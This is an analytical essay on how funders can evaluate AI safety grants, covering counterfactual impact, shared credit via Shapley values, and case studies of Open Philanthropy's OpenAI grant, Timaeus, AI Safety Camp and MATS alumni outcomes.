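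Adoption can also be temporary. In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP (Anthropic 2026). The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic's main argument was that less careful companies would take the lead if it slowed down alone. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, supported the change.

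METR had foreseen part of this. In 2023 it suggested that a developer that had exhausted its other options might continue if others' progress posed unacceptable risks, as long as the developer openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Still, a funder judging METR's work in 2024 would probably have listed Anthropic's promise to pause as a major result, but the promise lasted less than two and a half years.

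A funder of METR would also need evidence of two things that these documents don't cover. The first is that its money paid for the work on scaling policies, which METR's budgets and staff could confirm. The second is that at least one company delayed a model or improved its security because of its framework.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit lab. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

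Open Philanthropy recorded more of its reasoning than most funders do. It argued that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be far more influential than groups that work only on risk. Its questions for later were whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did or in the funder's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading labs, and whether the two organisations still agreed on the important issues. It planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. It also disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both OpenAI researchers, advised the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

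The prediction about OpenAI's importance came true. The lab created a for-profit arm in 2019, received $1 billion from Microsoft and later released ChatGPT. But OpenAI could have become just as important with someone else in Karnofsky's seat. He left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had co-founded Anthropic. He favoured Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, as his replacement. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner then lost her seat.

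There is almost no public evidence on the funder's first question, whether OpenAI did anything differently. The three-year review doesn't seem to have been published. A defender of the grant who had discussed it with Karnofsky reported that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but didn't say what they changed as a result. According to another account, which is second-hand, an Open Philanthropy employee believed that the seat had led to positive changes but couldn't describe them because of a confidentiality agreement. Both accounts may well be true, but they are at the bottom of the ranking, and an outsider can't use them to decide whether the seat was worth $30 million.

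Much of the argument over the $30 million grant to OpenAI has been about harm. Some critics think it helped OpenAI move faster, leaving less time to prepare for powerful AI. A defender of the grant answered that OpenAI would certainly have existed without it and would most likely have raised its next round sooner, since its original backers had offered up to $1 billion. A critic replied that research is unpredictable, and that extra money lets a lab make more attempts before it has to impress investors. Given how much others had offered, the grant probably had little effect on OpenAI's speed.

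This does not answer Hoffman's (2017) older objection in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He also assumed that OpenAI didn't need the money, and concluded that it must have been getting something else, which he thought was the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If he was right about the endorsement, it accounted for more of the grant's effect the more easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere. An evaluator could test this by asking researchers who joined OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 whether the funder's involvement influenced their decision. If hardly any of them had noticed it, Hoffman's explanation would be much weaker.

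Other people accept the original decision and think the mistake was failing to keep the seat. Better evidence about board meetings wouldn't settle everything, because people also disagree about whether OpenAI has been good for the world. OpenAI's defenders point to precedents it has set. After its 2025 restructuring, for example, the nonprofit kept a 26% stake and control of a committee with direct power over safety decisions, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. Someone who thinks the company mainly accelerated a dangerous race could accept every fact about Karnofsky's time on the board and still call the grant a failure.

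### Judging the advocate instead of the win

Policy grants raise the same difficulties, and luck affects their results even more. Levine's *how to evaluate advocacy* compares two long, expensive American campaigns. The campaign for health care reform ended in a major law, while the campaign on global warming had stalled by the time he wrote. This difference doesn't show that the health campaigners were better at their jobs.

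Teles and Schmitt (2011), in *The elusive craft of evaluating advocacy*, argue that funders should support many advocates and judge the total return over as long a period as they can, including whether policies last, rather than try to rate individual wins. Funders should mainly evaluate the advocates themselves. A good advocate has a sound strategy, adapts when circumstances change, is well connected, and makes other groups on the same side more effective. Judging this takes someone who can weigh incomplete information, much as an intelligence analyst does.

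If a skilled advocate doubles a bill's chance of passing from 5% to 10%, the bill still fails nine times out of ten, and half of the bills that pass would have passed anyway. To distinguish this advocate from one who made no difference by counting wins, a funder would need to see more than 400 campaigns by each, using the same standard as in the earlier calculation about citations. No AI safety funder will ever have that many. Sometimes a win also isn't visible. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and media work to protect the UK's AI Security Institute from political neglect, and if that work succeeds, the institute will just continue to exist.

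A funder who judges advocates by their skill can explain away any result, crediting the advocate if a bill passes and blaming bad luck if it fails. In a field where grantmakers and grantees often know each other, funders can also easily judge an advocate well connected just because the advocate is friendly with them. One article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes Teles and Schmitt's view that evaluating advocacy is mainly a craft, but argues for more rigour. In a reply to Teles and Schmitt in the same journal, professional evaluators agree that advocates can rarely predict how change will happen, but say that evaluators can still get an advocate to state the assumptions behind a strategy and check later which were wrong.

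Before each grant, the advocate could, with little effort, write down which officials matter, what would persuade them and what should happen within six months if the advocate is right. An advocate who expected a committee chair to back a bill, learned that she wouldn't and found another sponsor has shown the adaptability that Teles and Schmitt value, even if the bill fails. An advocate who still reports three years later that the chair is about to back the bill has not shown that adaptability. Someone outside the funder's circle should read the notes, and the funder should keep the notes of every advocate it paid, including those it no longer funds.

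## Estimating what would have happened without the grant

To estimate a grant's counterfactual impact, an evaluator has to ask three separate questions:

1. Would another funder have paid?
2. Would the grantee have done the work unpaid, from savings or alongside a job?
3. Would someone else have done equally good work, or filled the same job?

The answers differ even among the grants Manifund (2026) considers its best. Apollo Research received $335,000 from Manifund's regrantors between August and December 2023, after other funders had already given it $2 million, so it would clearly have existed without their money. Manifund finds this grant less exciting for that reason. Joseph Bloom, who builds tools for studying the inside of AI models, had been working independently for six months when he got $25,000 for another six, so he might have carried on for a while anyway. Rob Long, an expert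 on whether AI could be conscious, got $7,200 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. He probably wouldn't have done that work unpaid, and few other people could have done it.

In a survey by MATS (2024), 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. A funder could have saved the money spent on their stipends, but their willingness to work unpaid doesn't show that they could have done without the rest of the program. They might still have needed the mentors and the office.

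### When someone else would have done it

Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training, asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 to carry out four projects. It received $80,680, and other funders supplied the rest of what it needed to keep going. According to Timaeus' *Final update and close-out* (2026), it never built the detector it had planned for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves). Someone else independently proposed and successfully completed a similar project. Other researchers also arrived at some of the key ideas behind another of the four projects, which made it less valuable. If the donors had paid in full and Timaeus had built its detector, the final report would have listed an achievement that the field was about to get anyway.

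An AI company might also have done the work without the grant. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies will pay for safety research that protects their brand and keeps them out of court, until another dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities. If so, a grant for similar research changes little, while one for more ambitious research or policy advocacy can change a lot. This argument is probably too simple, because a company may not think of the work or may do it a year late, and governments have reason to trust an outsider's tests more than the company's own. But it is still a good reason to ask what a company would have done before crediting a grant with a new safeguard.

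When a grant helps someone win a research job, the job would usually have gone to the runner-up otherwise. If the runner-up would have done it 90% as well, the employer gains only a tenth of the job's value. But if she then takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, the field gains almost a whole researcher. If she leaves the field instead, it has only swapped one researcher for a slightly better one. So the same placement can add a lot where employers can't fill their jobs, and very little where each job has several good applicants.

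### The gain in the chance of success

The first two questions fit into one formula. If *p* is the chance that another funder steps in when this one refuses, then

gain = P(success with the grant) − [*p* × P(success with other funding) + (1 − *p*) × P(success unfunded)]

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of success with the grant, the same chance with another funder's money, and a 20% chance unfunded, and that another funder is as likely as not to step in. Then

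gain = 0.6 − [0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2] = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

A funder who ignored other funders would claim 0.4, and one who also ignored the chance that the grantee might succeed without funding would claim 0.6. The result falls from 0.32 to 0.08 as *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

A project's success is evidence that the idea was sound, and a sound idea would probably have worked with someone else's money too. Success therefore also raises the estimate of what would have happened without the grant. If every project that succeeds with the grant would also have succeeded with other funding, and a third of them (0.2 / 0.6) would have succeeded unfunded, the gain for a known success is 1 − [0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.33], or about 0.33. Replacing only the first 0.6 with 1 gives a gain of 0.6, which is too high because it leaves the estimate without the grant unchanged.

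The third question needs one more step. If some other team has an independent chance *r* of producing an equally good result, the grant matters only when that team fails, so the evaluator should multiply the gain by (1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.5, the gain of 0.2 falls to 0.1. (This treats a second copy of the result as worthless, which is a little harsh, since research is more convincing when two teams agree.)

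### What the other funder does with its money

If another funder would have stepped in without this grant, that funder can now spend its money elsewhere. If it spends the money on something useful, this grant deserves some credit. In the example, suppose the other funder's next choice is a project of equal value, where its money adds 0.1 to the chance of success. The money is freed half the time, so the total gain rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

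Global health has the most developed version of this sum. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) compares two places where a charity gives children medicine to prevent malaria. If GiveWell didn't pay, there would be a 20% chance of one of the two largest malaria funders stepping in in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, and a 65% chance in Togo. GiveWell thinks money from one of these funders, the Global Fund, would otherwise do about 14% as much good. In a simplified calculation that uses this figure for both funders and ignores the government, each dollar keeps

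- in Sokoto: 1 − 0.20 × (1 − 0.14) = 83% of its value
- in Togo: 1 − 0.65 × (1 − 0.14) = 44% of its value

This accounts for much of the difference between GiveWell's final estimates for Sokoto and Togo, which are about 30 and 11 times the value of giving people cash.

The discount for AI safety grants may well be smaller, because other funders are often looking for the same kind of project. If their next choice is 80% as good as this one, a 65% chance that they would have funded this one reduces the grant's value by only 13%. This assumes they can find that next choice, but a funder short of staff, as Coefficient Giving says it is, might leave the money unspent for a year.

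Grants can also draw in other funders, but a grant should get credit only for how much more good those funders' money does than it would have done otherwise. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives an invented example in which a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money, so the charity's $5,000 added 750. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. When another donor gives such a group a dollar, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, can therefore give it about a dollar more. If Good Ventures' next-best use of its dollar is 70% as good, the donor's dollar achieves 1 + (1 − 0.7) = 1.3 dollars' worth of good.

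### Work that only starts sooner

Some grants fund work that would probably have happened anyway, but make it happen sooner. Fast Grants, a programme set up in 2020 to pay for Covid-19 research quickly, later surveyed its recipients. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), by one of the programme's founders, reports that 32% said the money had sped up their work by a few months, roughly what the founders had hoped for. Another 64% said the work would not have happened at all without the grant. That is a striking result, though grateful recipients may exaggerate. The answers cover only whether and when recipients would have done the work themselves, since a scientist can't easily know whether a rival laboratory would have run the same experiment.

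An evaluator should record speed separately from the gain in the chance of success. If there is an 80% chance that another funder would have paid five months later, the expected head start is 0.8 × 5 = 4 months. The formula already accounts for the 20% chance that no other funder would have paid.

The value of starting four months earlier depends on what happens later. Suppose a group's research is useful only until around 2030. The earlier start then gives the group four extra months at the end, when it is most skilled, and these could be worth far more than its first four months. But the group may lose the entire head start if it later has to wait for a funder's annual round or for better AI models to experiment on.

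Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) makes the optimistic case. It cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research, and concludes that helping a safety project start three months earlier is very valuable. That would follow if the project were still three months further along at that point than it would have been without the help. Anyone evaluating a 2023 grant has to check whether the head start has lasted.

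### What Manifund can claim for Timaeus

Manifund's own example is Timaeus. Four Manifund regrantors gave the team $143,000 in August 2023, its first research funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving made two grants totalling $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

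Manifund treats Timaeus as if it had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, which is $32 million, or 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. On that basis, Manifund's $143,000 stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had regranted in total.

This estimate is generous even if we accept the comparison to a startup. A startup's investors own a smaller share each time it sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself each year, the three later years would have cut the first investors' share by about half, and the stake would be worth $3.9 million. Also, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

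A bigger problem is that the $160 million shows how much a funder is willing to spend, whereas a startup's price reflects the profits investors expect. Coefficient Giving's decision is some evidence that well-informed people thought highly of the team. But if Resolution achieves nothing, Manifund's calculation will still give a 53-fold return.

It also leaves out what would have happened without Manifund. When the team wrote its Manifund proposal, before the decision, no other funder had committed money, but the team had already sent similar requests to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. It had also run a conference for about 180 people and published its research plan. Timaeus says it began planning in June 2023, two months before the grant. This suggests the project was well under way and had a good chance of finding money elsewhere.

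In a 2025 review, Manifund agreed that Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway. Jesse Hoogland, the founder, said the grant let the team start months earlier. He was also "pretty sure" that Manifund's public backing had helped significantly with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hoogland's gratitude for the grant may bias his account, but the head start fits the dates, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund could say whether the backing mattered.

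It is more doubtful that those months made Resolution possible. Four of the seven founders Resolution names came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving describes Resolution as led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK AI Security Institute and might have founded something similar without the Timaeus founders. Resolution also attributes its timing to recent progress in AI, which had only just made it feasible to automate much of its research. If Timaeus had started a few months later in 2023, Resolution would probably have begun at about the same time.

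This rough calculation uses invented probabilities. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Timaeus would never have got going without Manifund, and that Manifund's 20% share is right. The grant then moved an expected $3.2 million of Coefficient Giving's money to Resolution. Coefficient Giving would have spent that money on something else, and if that was 80% as valuable, the gain is a fifth of $3.2 million, or $640,000. This is about 4.5 times what Manifund's regrantors gave, and it leaves out the value of the head start.

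That would be a very good grant, but the inputs are uncertain. With a 20% chance and an alternative half as valuable, the gain is $3.2 million, or 22 times the cost. With a 2% chance and an alternative 90% as valuable, it is $64,000, less than half the cost. The first funder can fairly claim credit for a head start of some months and an uncertain increase in the chance that Timaeus existed at all, but not for a fixed share of the $160 million just because it was first.

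### Adding up the claims

MATS also has a claim to some of the credit for Timaeus. According to the Timaeus entry in MATS's alumni survey, something like its research agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, but MATS probably sped it up by more than a year. This claim overlaps with Manifund's because Evan Hubinger, one of the four regrantors, knew Hoogland's work from mentoring him at MATS. Without MATS, Manifund might not have made the grant, so adding Manifund's months to MATS's year could count the same months twice.

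Two funders can double count a project's value even when each is truthful about its own impact. Suppose a project worth *V* needs money from both A and B, and fails if either refuses. Each funder can truthfully say that *V* would have been lost without its grant, so their claims add up to 2*V*. Now suppose instead that either funder would have paid for the whole project if the other had refused. Then neither grant changed the outcome, and the claims add up to 0, although the project is still worth *V*.

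The Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies cooperation, divides the credit so that it always adds up to the total. Imagine the funders joining one at a time, note how much value each adds on joining, and average over every possible order. With two funders there are two orders, so if *v* is the value that a given set of funders would produce,

A's share = ½ × *v*(A alone) + ½ × [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B alone)]

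| | Both needed | Either would do |
|---|---|---|
| Value with one funder alone | 0 | *V* |
| Value with both | *V* | *V* |
| Simple counterfactual, each | *V* | 0 |
| Simple counterfactuals, total | 2*V* | 0 |
| Shapley value, each | ½ × 0 + ½ × (*V* − 0) = *V*/2 | ½ × *V* + ½ × (*V* − *V*) = *V*/2 |
| Shapley values, total | *V* | *V* |

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argues that donors should try to maximise their Shapley value, which is their share of the credit, instead of their simple counterfactual impact. In one example, which Sempere credits to another writer, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, which needs both donations, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If each wants the largest counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project, because each can then claim all 15 units. This produces 15 units in total, while the separate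 projects would have produced 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so donors who maximised Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

A defender of simple counterfactuals can reply that Alice should have asked what Bob would do if she switched. If he would switch to a separate project too, she is choosing between 15 units and 20, so she should switch by an ordinary counterfactual comparison. If Bob has already paid for half of the joint project and can't get his money back, she should join him, because his $1,000 will otherwise achieve nothing. On this view, the individual claims are correct and the mistake is in adding them. To find out what A and B achieved together, an evaluator should ask what would have happened if both had refused, and the answer is *V* in both columns of the table.

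The reply is right about decisions, because a funder should choose its next grant by what it would change now, while credit shares divide up a result that has already happened. Suppose ten funders must each give $100,000 to a project whose results are worth $800,000. They shouldn't start, since the project costs $1 million. But if nine have already paid and can't recover their money, the tenth can get $800,000 worth of results for $100,000. Its Shapley share is only $80,000, so a funder that followed the share would let the project collapse. Shapley shares can also lead to the opposite mistake when either of two funders could cover a project alone. If the first has already paid in full, the second would still get a share of *V*/2 for a donation that adds nothing.

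Shares of the credit also depend on how the evaluator counts participants. Sempere gives the example of a charity that spends $100,000 reminding parents in an Indian state to vaccinate their children. The charity pays about $0.40 per vaccination if the government counts as one participant, and $2.20 if the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. Manifund could use this to claim more credit. If Timaeus had needed both Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each funder would get half the credit. If all four Manifund regrantors were necessary and counted separately, there would be five participants, and the regrantors would together get four-fifths.

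Shapley values can also give credit to people who did nothing. Sempere imagines a job worth 100 units with several equally good applicants who have nothing else to do. With three applicants, the employer's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.3, including the two who don't get the job. A funder that had trained those two could claim 16.7 units for work that neither of them did.

Shares do have a use when funders want to divide a reward. Manifund wants successful early funders to have more money to give next time, which requires splitting a fixed sum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already has a similar scheme, in which volunteers with small budgets make quick "speculation grants". The fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* explains that these budgets change as the fund settles what it calls impact futures. The accounts for its second round of 2023 show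 a simpler way to avoid double counting. Where a speculation grant had already covered an award that Lightspeed Grants recommended, the fund lists the money under Lightspeed in the total recommended and under the actual payer in the total distributed.

Such rewards might also help with what Manifund calls "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay. A funder that expects others to step in will estimate a high *p* and see little point in giving. If they all reason this way, nobody pays, and the true *p* is close to zero.

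### Finding evidence for the guesses

GiveWell has spent years estimating what would have happened without its grants, and it still calls its figures subjective guesses. When a reader of its 2024 post asked why it chose 20% and not 1% or 80%, GiveWell replied that it needs a single number to make a decision and publishes ranges elsewhere. An AI safety funder won't get precise numbers either, but it can do better than guessing after the fact.

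The easiest way to get evidence is to ask applicants before the funding decision. Applicants want to look as if they need the money, so the form should ask for facts that someone can check later: where else they have applied and for how much, when they will hear back, how long their savings will last, and what they will do in the first month after a refusal. It should also ask what they would do with half the money. The line in the Timaeus proposal about its other applications is more useful today than anything the team could remember about its prospects in 2023. Broader questions are less useful. When MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done if they hadn't joined, 24% mentioned independent alignment research and 21% a job at a technology company outside the field. They could give several answers, so the figures don't show how many would have done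 either.

A funder can check *p* by following up on projects it refused. GiveWell looked at mosquito net distributions that a charity had considered but not funded, and found that other funders had paid for some of them. In 2018 it estimated that a typical extra distribution had about a 40% chance of going unfunded without the charity. A safety funder could list every project it seriously considered but refused in one year, then count twelve months later how many had found other money, how many had gone ahead without it and how many had stopped. If 22 out of 40 found money, *p* is about 0.55, give or take roughly 15 percentage points. The projects that went ahead unfunded give a first estimate of P(success unfunded).

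Refused projects are usually weaker than accepted ones, so these figures will tend to be too low for the grants the funder made. Projects it turned down for other reasons, such as a conflict of interest or a lack of staff time, are a fairer guide. Partly funded projects help too, as when other funders kept Timaeus going after it received an eighth of what it had asked Manifund for. (Comparing the later careers of accepted and rejected people needs more care, and has its own section.)

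Other funders know things that applicants don't, so before making a grant, a grantmaker can ask two or three of them whether they have seen the proposal, whether they would fund it if she refused, and what they would fund instead. Their answers can also immediately resolve a game of funder chicken, in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. If she asks only after the project has become famous, hindsight bias will affect their answers.

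For jobs, a funder should ask the hiring manager within a few weeks of the appointment. The newcomer with six months' salary can describe how the grant changed her plans, but she didn't hear the company discuss the other candidates. The funder might ask how close the runner-up came, how long the post would have stayed open, and whether the employer would have hired for it at all without this candidate. It also needs to know whether the runner-up went on to another safety job, but not her name. Managers may flatter their new colleague, so "we had two others we'd have been happy with" is more informative than praise.

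## Measuring career changes with surveys and tracking

Most training programmes publish a placement rate, the share of their alumni who now work in AI safety. This is a sensible measure because funders pay for these programmes mainly to bring people into the field, and an outsider can check a job more easily than an improvement in someone's skills. Programmes rarely publish anything about the runners-up for the jobs their alumni took.

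One group of people can have several placement rates. Suppose 100 people finish a programme and 50 answer a survey a year later. Of these 50, 20 have a job at a safety organisation, 12 do independent research, 8 are studying for a related PhD, and 10 have gone back to other work.

| What counts as success | Divided by | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Everyone who finished | 20% |
| Jobs | Everyone who replied | 40% |
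| Jobs and independent research | Everyone who replied | 64% |
| Jobs, independent research and PhDs | Everyone who replied | 80% |

A programme has to settle its definitions before a cohort starts, so that it can't pick the most flattering row afterwards. It should write down which jobs count, how long after the programme it will check, and which group it will use as the denominator, preferably everyone who started. It should also publish the response rate, because readers can't tell the first row from the second without it. One of MATS's leaders says its most important results usually take 6 to 18 months to appear, so a check after three months would miss many of them.

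It also helps to record what people were doing before a program. The team behind one online alignment course reviewed the applications of the 342 people it had accepted and estimated that 18 of them (5%) already worked on AI safety. Without that estimate, those jobs could later have been counted as results of the course.

### How many researchers AI Safety Camp produced

*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, published by the research consultancy Arb Research in January 2024, is the most thorough public attempt to go beyond a placement rate. The camp groups newcomers into teams that work on a research project for some weeks, in recent years online and part-time. Arb tried two methods of counting the participants who became safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp.

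The first was a survey of people from every camp. Only 24, about 10%, replied. Four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Four out of 24 is 17%, but people with strong feelings about a programme are the most likely to answer a survey about it, so Arb also calculated a more cautious figure. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

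Arb's second method, which didn't depend on replies, was to look up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. It found that 21 of them (20.8%) had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it, excluding the camp project and its follow-ups. Some of the 21 had earlier research experience in AI or a related field and might well have published anyway. Excluding them left 8 people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Arb considered this the most reasonable of its figures, and estimated with 70% confidence that the camp would convert 5–10% of its participants if it continued unchanged.

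The organisers were proposing to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed about 100 participants. The cost of one new researcher is then

cost = budget / (100 × share converted)

| Share converted | Basis | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Called the camp pivotal, with silence counted as no effect | $37,500 | $187,500 |
| 7.9% | Plausibly changed direction | $7,600 | $38,000 |
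| 20.8% | First publication came after the camp | $2,900 | $14,400 |

The highest figure is 65 times the lowest, because the budget varies by a factor of 5 and the conversion rate by a factor of 13. Arb's summary gives a much narrower range of $12,000 to $30,000, because it pairs the small budget with a 5% conversion rate and the large budget with 10%. The other two pairings, which appear later in the assessment, give $6,000 and $60,000.

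The numbers of people are also very small. Arb counted four "pivotal" replies in one passage and five in another. Counting the fifth reply would raise the lowest conversion rate from 1.6% to 2.0% and cut the highest cost per researcher from $187,500 to $150,000. The tracking found 8 people out of 101, which would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 4% and 15%.

The table is still useful to a donor. Arb estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's database that a year's salary for a newcomer to build research skills cost $53,000, and only one of the table's six figures is higher. Arb's estimate also favors those grants, because it assumes that each one produced a researcher the field would otherwise have lost. By comparison, the camp looks cheap unless the large budget and the lowest conversion rate both apply.

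The comparison leaves out some costs. Participants gave their time unpaid, and the camp takes people at an early stage, so many need more training before anyone will hire them. One alumnus described going from the camp to two rounds of MATS and then to grant-funded independent research. The camp's budget covers only the first of these steps, and the later ones also cost money.

### What the eight careers can and cannot prove

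The 7.9% could be too high or too low. Arb acknowledges that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have entered the field without it. But Arb also removed 13 people because of their research experience, and the camp may have persuaded a few of them to switch from other AI work to safety. Counting publications also misses anyone who went into policy or operations, and it includes AI papers that have nothing to do with safety.

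Publications had to stand in for quality as well. Arb decided not to judge the research itself, partly because it is often unclear whether a piece of work helps safety or mainly makes AI more capable. As a result, someone with one minor paper counts for as much as someone who opens a new line of research. That is a serious limitation if results are heavy-tailed. Arb named Fabien Roger, by then at Redwood Research, as typical of the eight, which is encouraging, but it would not have taken long to have a specialist read one paper by each of them. (Some evaluators try to adjust a researcher's years for quality, which a later section covers.)

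A past conversion rate may not apply to later camps either. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund felt good about the fund's grants to the early camps but recommended against funding a later one because its project leads seemed markedly weaker. A reader of the assessment objected that the camps had differed too much in format and leadership to evaluate as a single program. Arb largely agreed, and said this was why it trusted the tracking of three similar online camps more than the survey of all the camps.

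The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and Arb's two directors are alumni of the camp with friends in its community. The directors and the organisers commented on a draft. One director, Gavin Leech, was among the respondents who called the camp pivotal, and the assessment presents him as a typical researcher the camp produced. Sam Holton, who led the work, had no such ties and had expected to find almost nobody whose path had changed. Arb also published the unflattering 1.6%, so there is no obvious sign that it softened the findings. But choosing which 8 of the 21 people to count took judgement, and it would be worth having someone with no ties to the camp make the same choice from the same list.

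### What MATS learned from its alumni

MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research. Independent research may be a deliberate choice or a way of filling the time between jobs. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

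The response rate implies that there were about 156 alumni, of whom 56 were known to be working on alignment. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the true share was 36%, and if they had all stayed it was 90%. A random sample would narrow this range with little work. If MATS looked up a random 20 of the 84 alumni who didn't reply and found 12 working on alignment, the overall share would be about 68%, give or take 10 percentage points. MATS said at the time that it was looking up where each alumnus had ended up. In its recruitment post for summer 2026, MATS counts 446 fellows so far and repeats the figure of about 80% of alumni in AI safety or security, without defining it.

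Shrinking denominators can also make a number sound better than it is. In the 2024 survey, 54% of respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job, and of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. That makes at most about 25 people, or roughly a third of the respondents and a sixth of all alumni. (Others may have found work in some other way, or already had it.)

Even with a complete list of employers, some jobs would be hard to classify. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on making AI more capable, then corrected this to 1.4%, because two of the five people had finished the programme too late to be in the survey's scope and two others had replied after the cut-off. Of the three alumni within scope who chose this category, two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of these also worked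 on alignment. According to MATS, the third was working on startups meant to improve AI safety. Reasonable people could count the third as a success and disagree about the other two. In a group of 72, reclassifying one person changes the rate by more than a percentage point.

### Asking people what changed their path

The 2024 survey also relied on *self-attribution*, a participant's own report of how much a programme changed their path. MATS found that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines two very different answers. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" an 80% chance, the share of respondents who owe a publication to MATS could be anywhere from 16% (if all 78% chose "possibly") to 62% (if all 78% chose "probably"). MATS could have avoided this problem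 by asking for a percentage or reporting the two answers separately.

Publications are also hard to credit to a programme. A paper that began with a MATS mentor would not exist in the same form without MATS, but its author might have written a different paper instead. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, and someone keen enough to apply for a research programme might well have written one anyway.

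Participants know things that outsiders don't, such as whether they were about to give up and take another job. But gratitude can bias their answers, as with Fast Grants, and they can easily remember a programme that felt important as a turning point. One way to test their answers would be to survey and track the same people. Arb had both kinds of data on AI Safety Camp, but didn't report whether the respondents who called the camp pivotal were also the ones whose records showed a change of direction.

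MATS deserves credit for asking whether the programme had made anything worse, and most respondents said no. One had found the experience slightly negative overall and had become less involved in the field. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Both outcomes are results of the programme, but the second would count as a plain success in a placement rate. Arb, by contrast, assumed that AI Safety Camp had no negative effects.

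### Two versions of the 2025 results

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The results appear in MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses meant mainly to improve how the programme selects its fellows. MATS warns that participation was voluntary, that engaged and successful alumni are overrepresented, and that readers should treat the results as an upper bound.

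The employment figures need even more caution. In the summary, MATS puts the share of respondents at AI safety organisations at "50–80%+", depending on the cohort. In the table, which covers 106 of the respondents, no cohort is below 83% and the average is 95%. The same table puts 81% of them at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Some employers might count as both, but it is hard to believe that four-fifths of alumni work at a handful of companies. It seems more likely that someone miscoded the answers. A funder shouldn't quote either figure until MATS explains the difference.

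The publication figures are more believable, and they show why the date of measurement matters. Of the 20 respondents whose last cohort belonged to the fourth or fifth programme, 17 had published something since, compared with only 12 of the 33 from the eighth. The eighth programme had only just taken place, so its fellows had had very little time to publish. Someone who ignored the dates might conclude that MATS was getting worse.

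In 2026 one of MATS's leaders said the organisation was working on an updated impact analysis, which does not seem to have come out yet.

### Tracking 647 people on LinkedIn

An evaluator can read public profiles instead of running a survey. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 profiles from nine research and policy fellowships, including MATS. About 80% of the people seemed to be working in AI safety. When a reader asked how he had defined this, Clay said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He described the result as a rough indication only.

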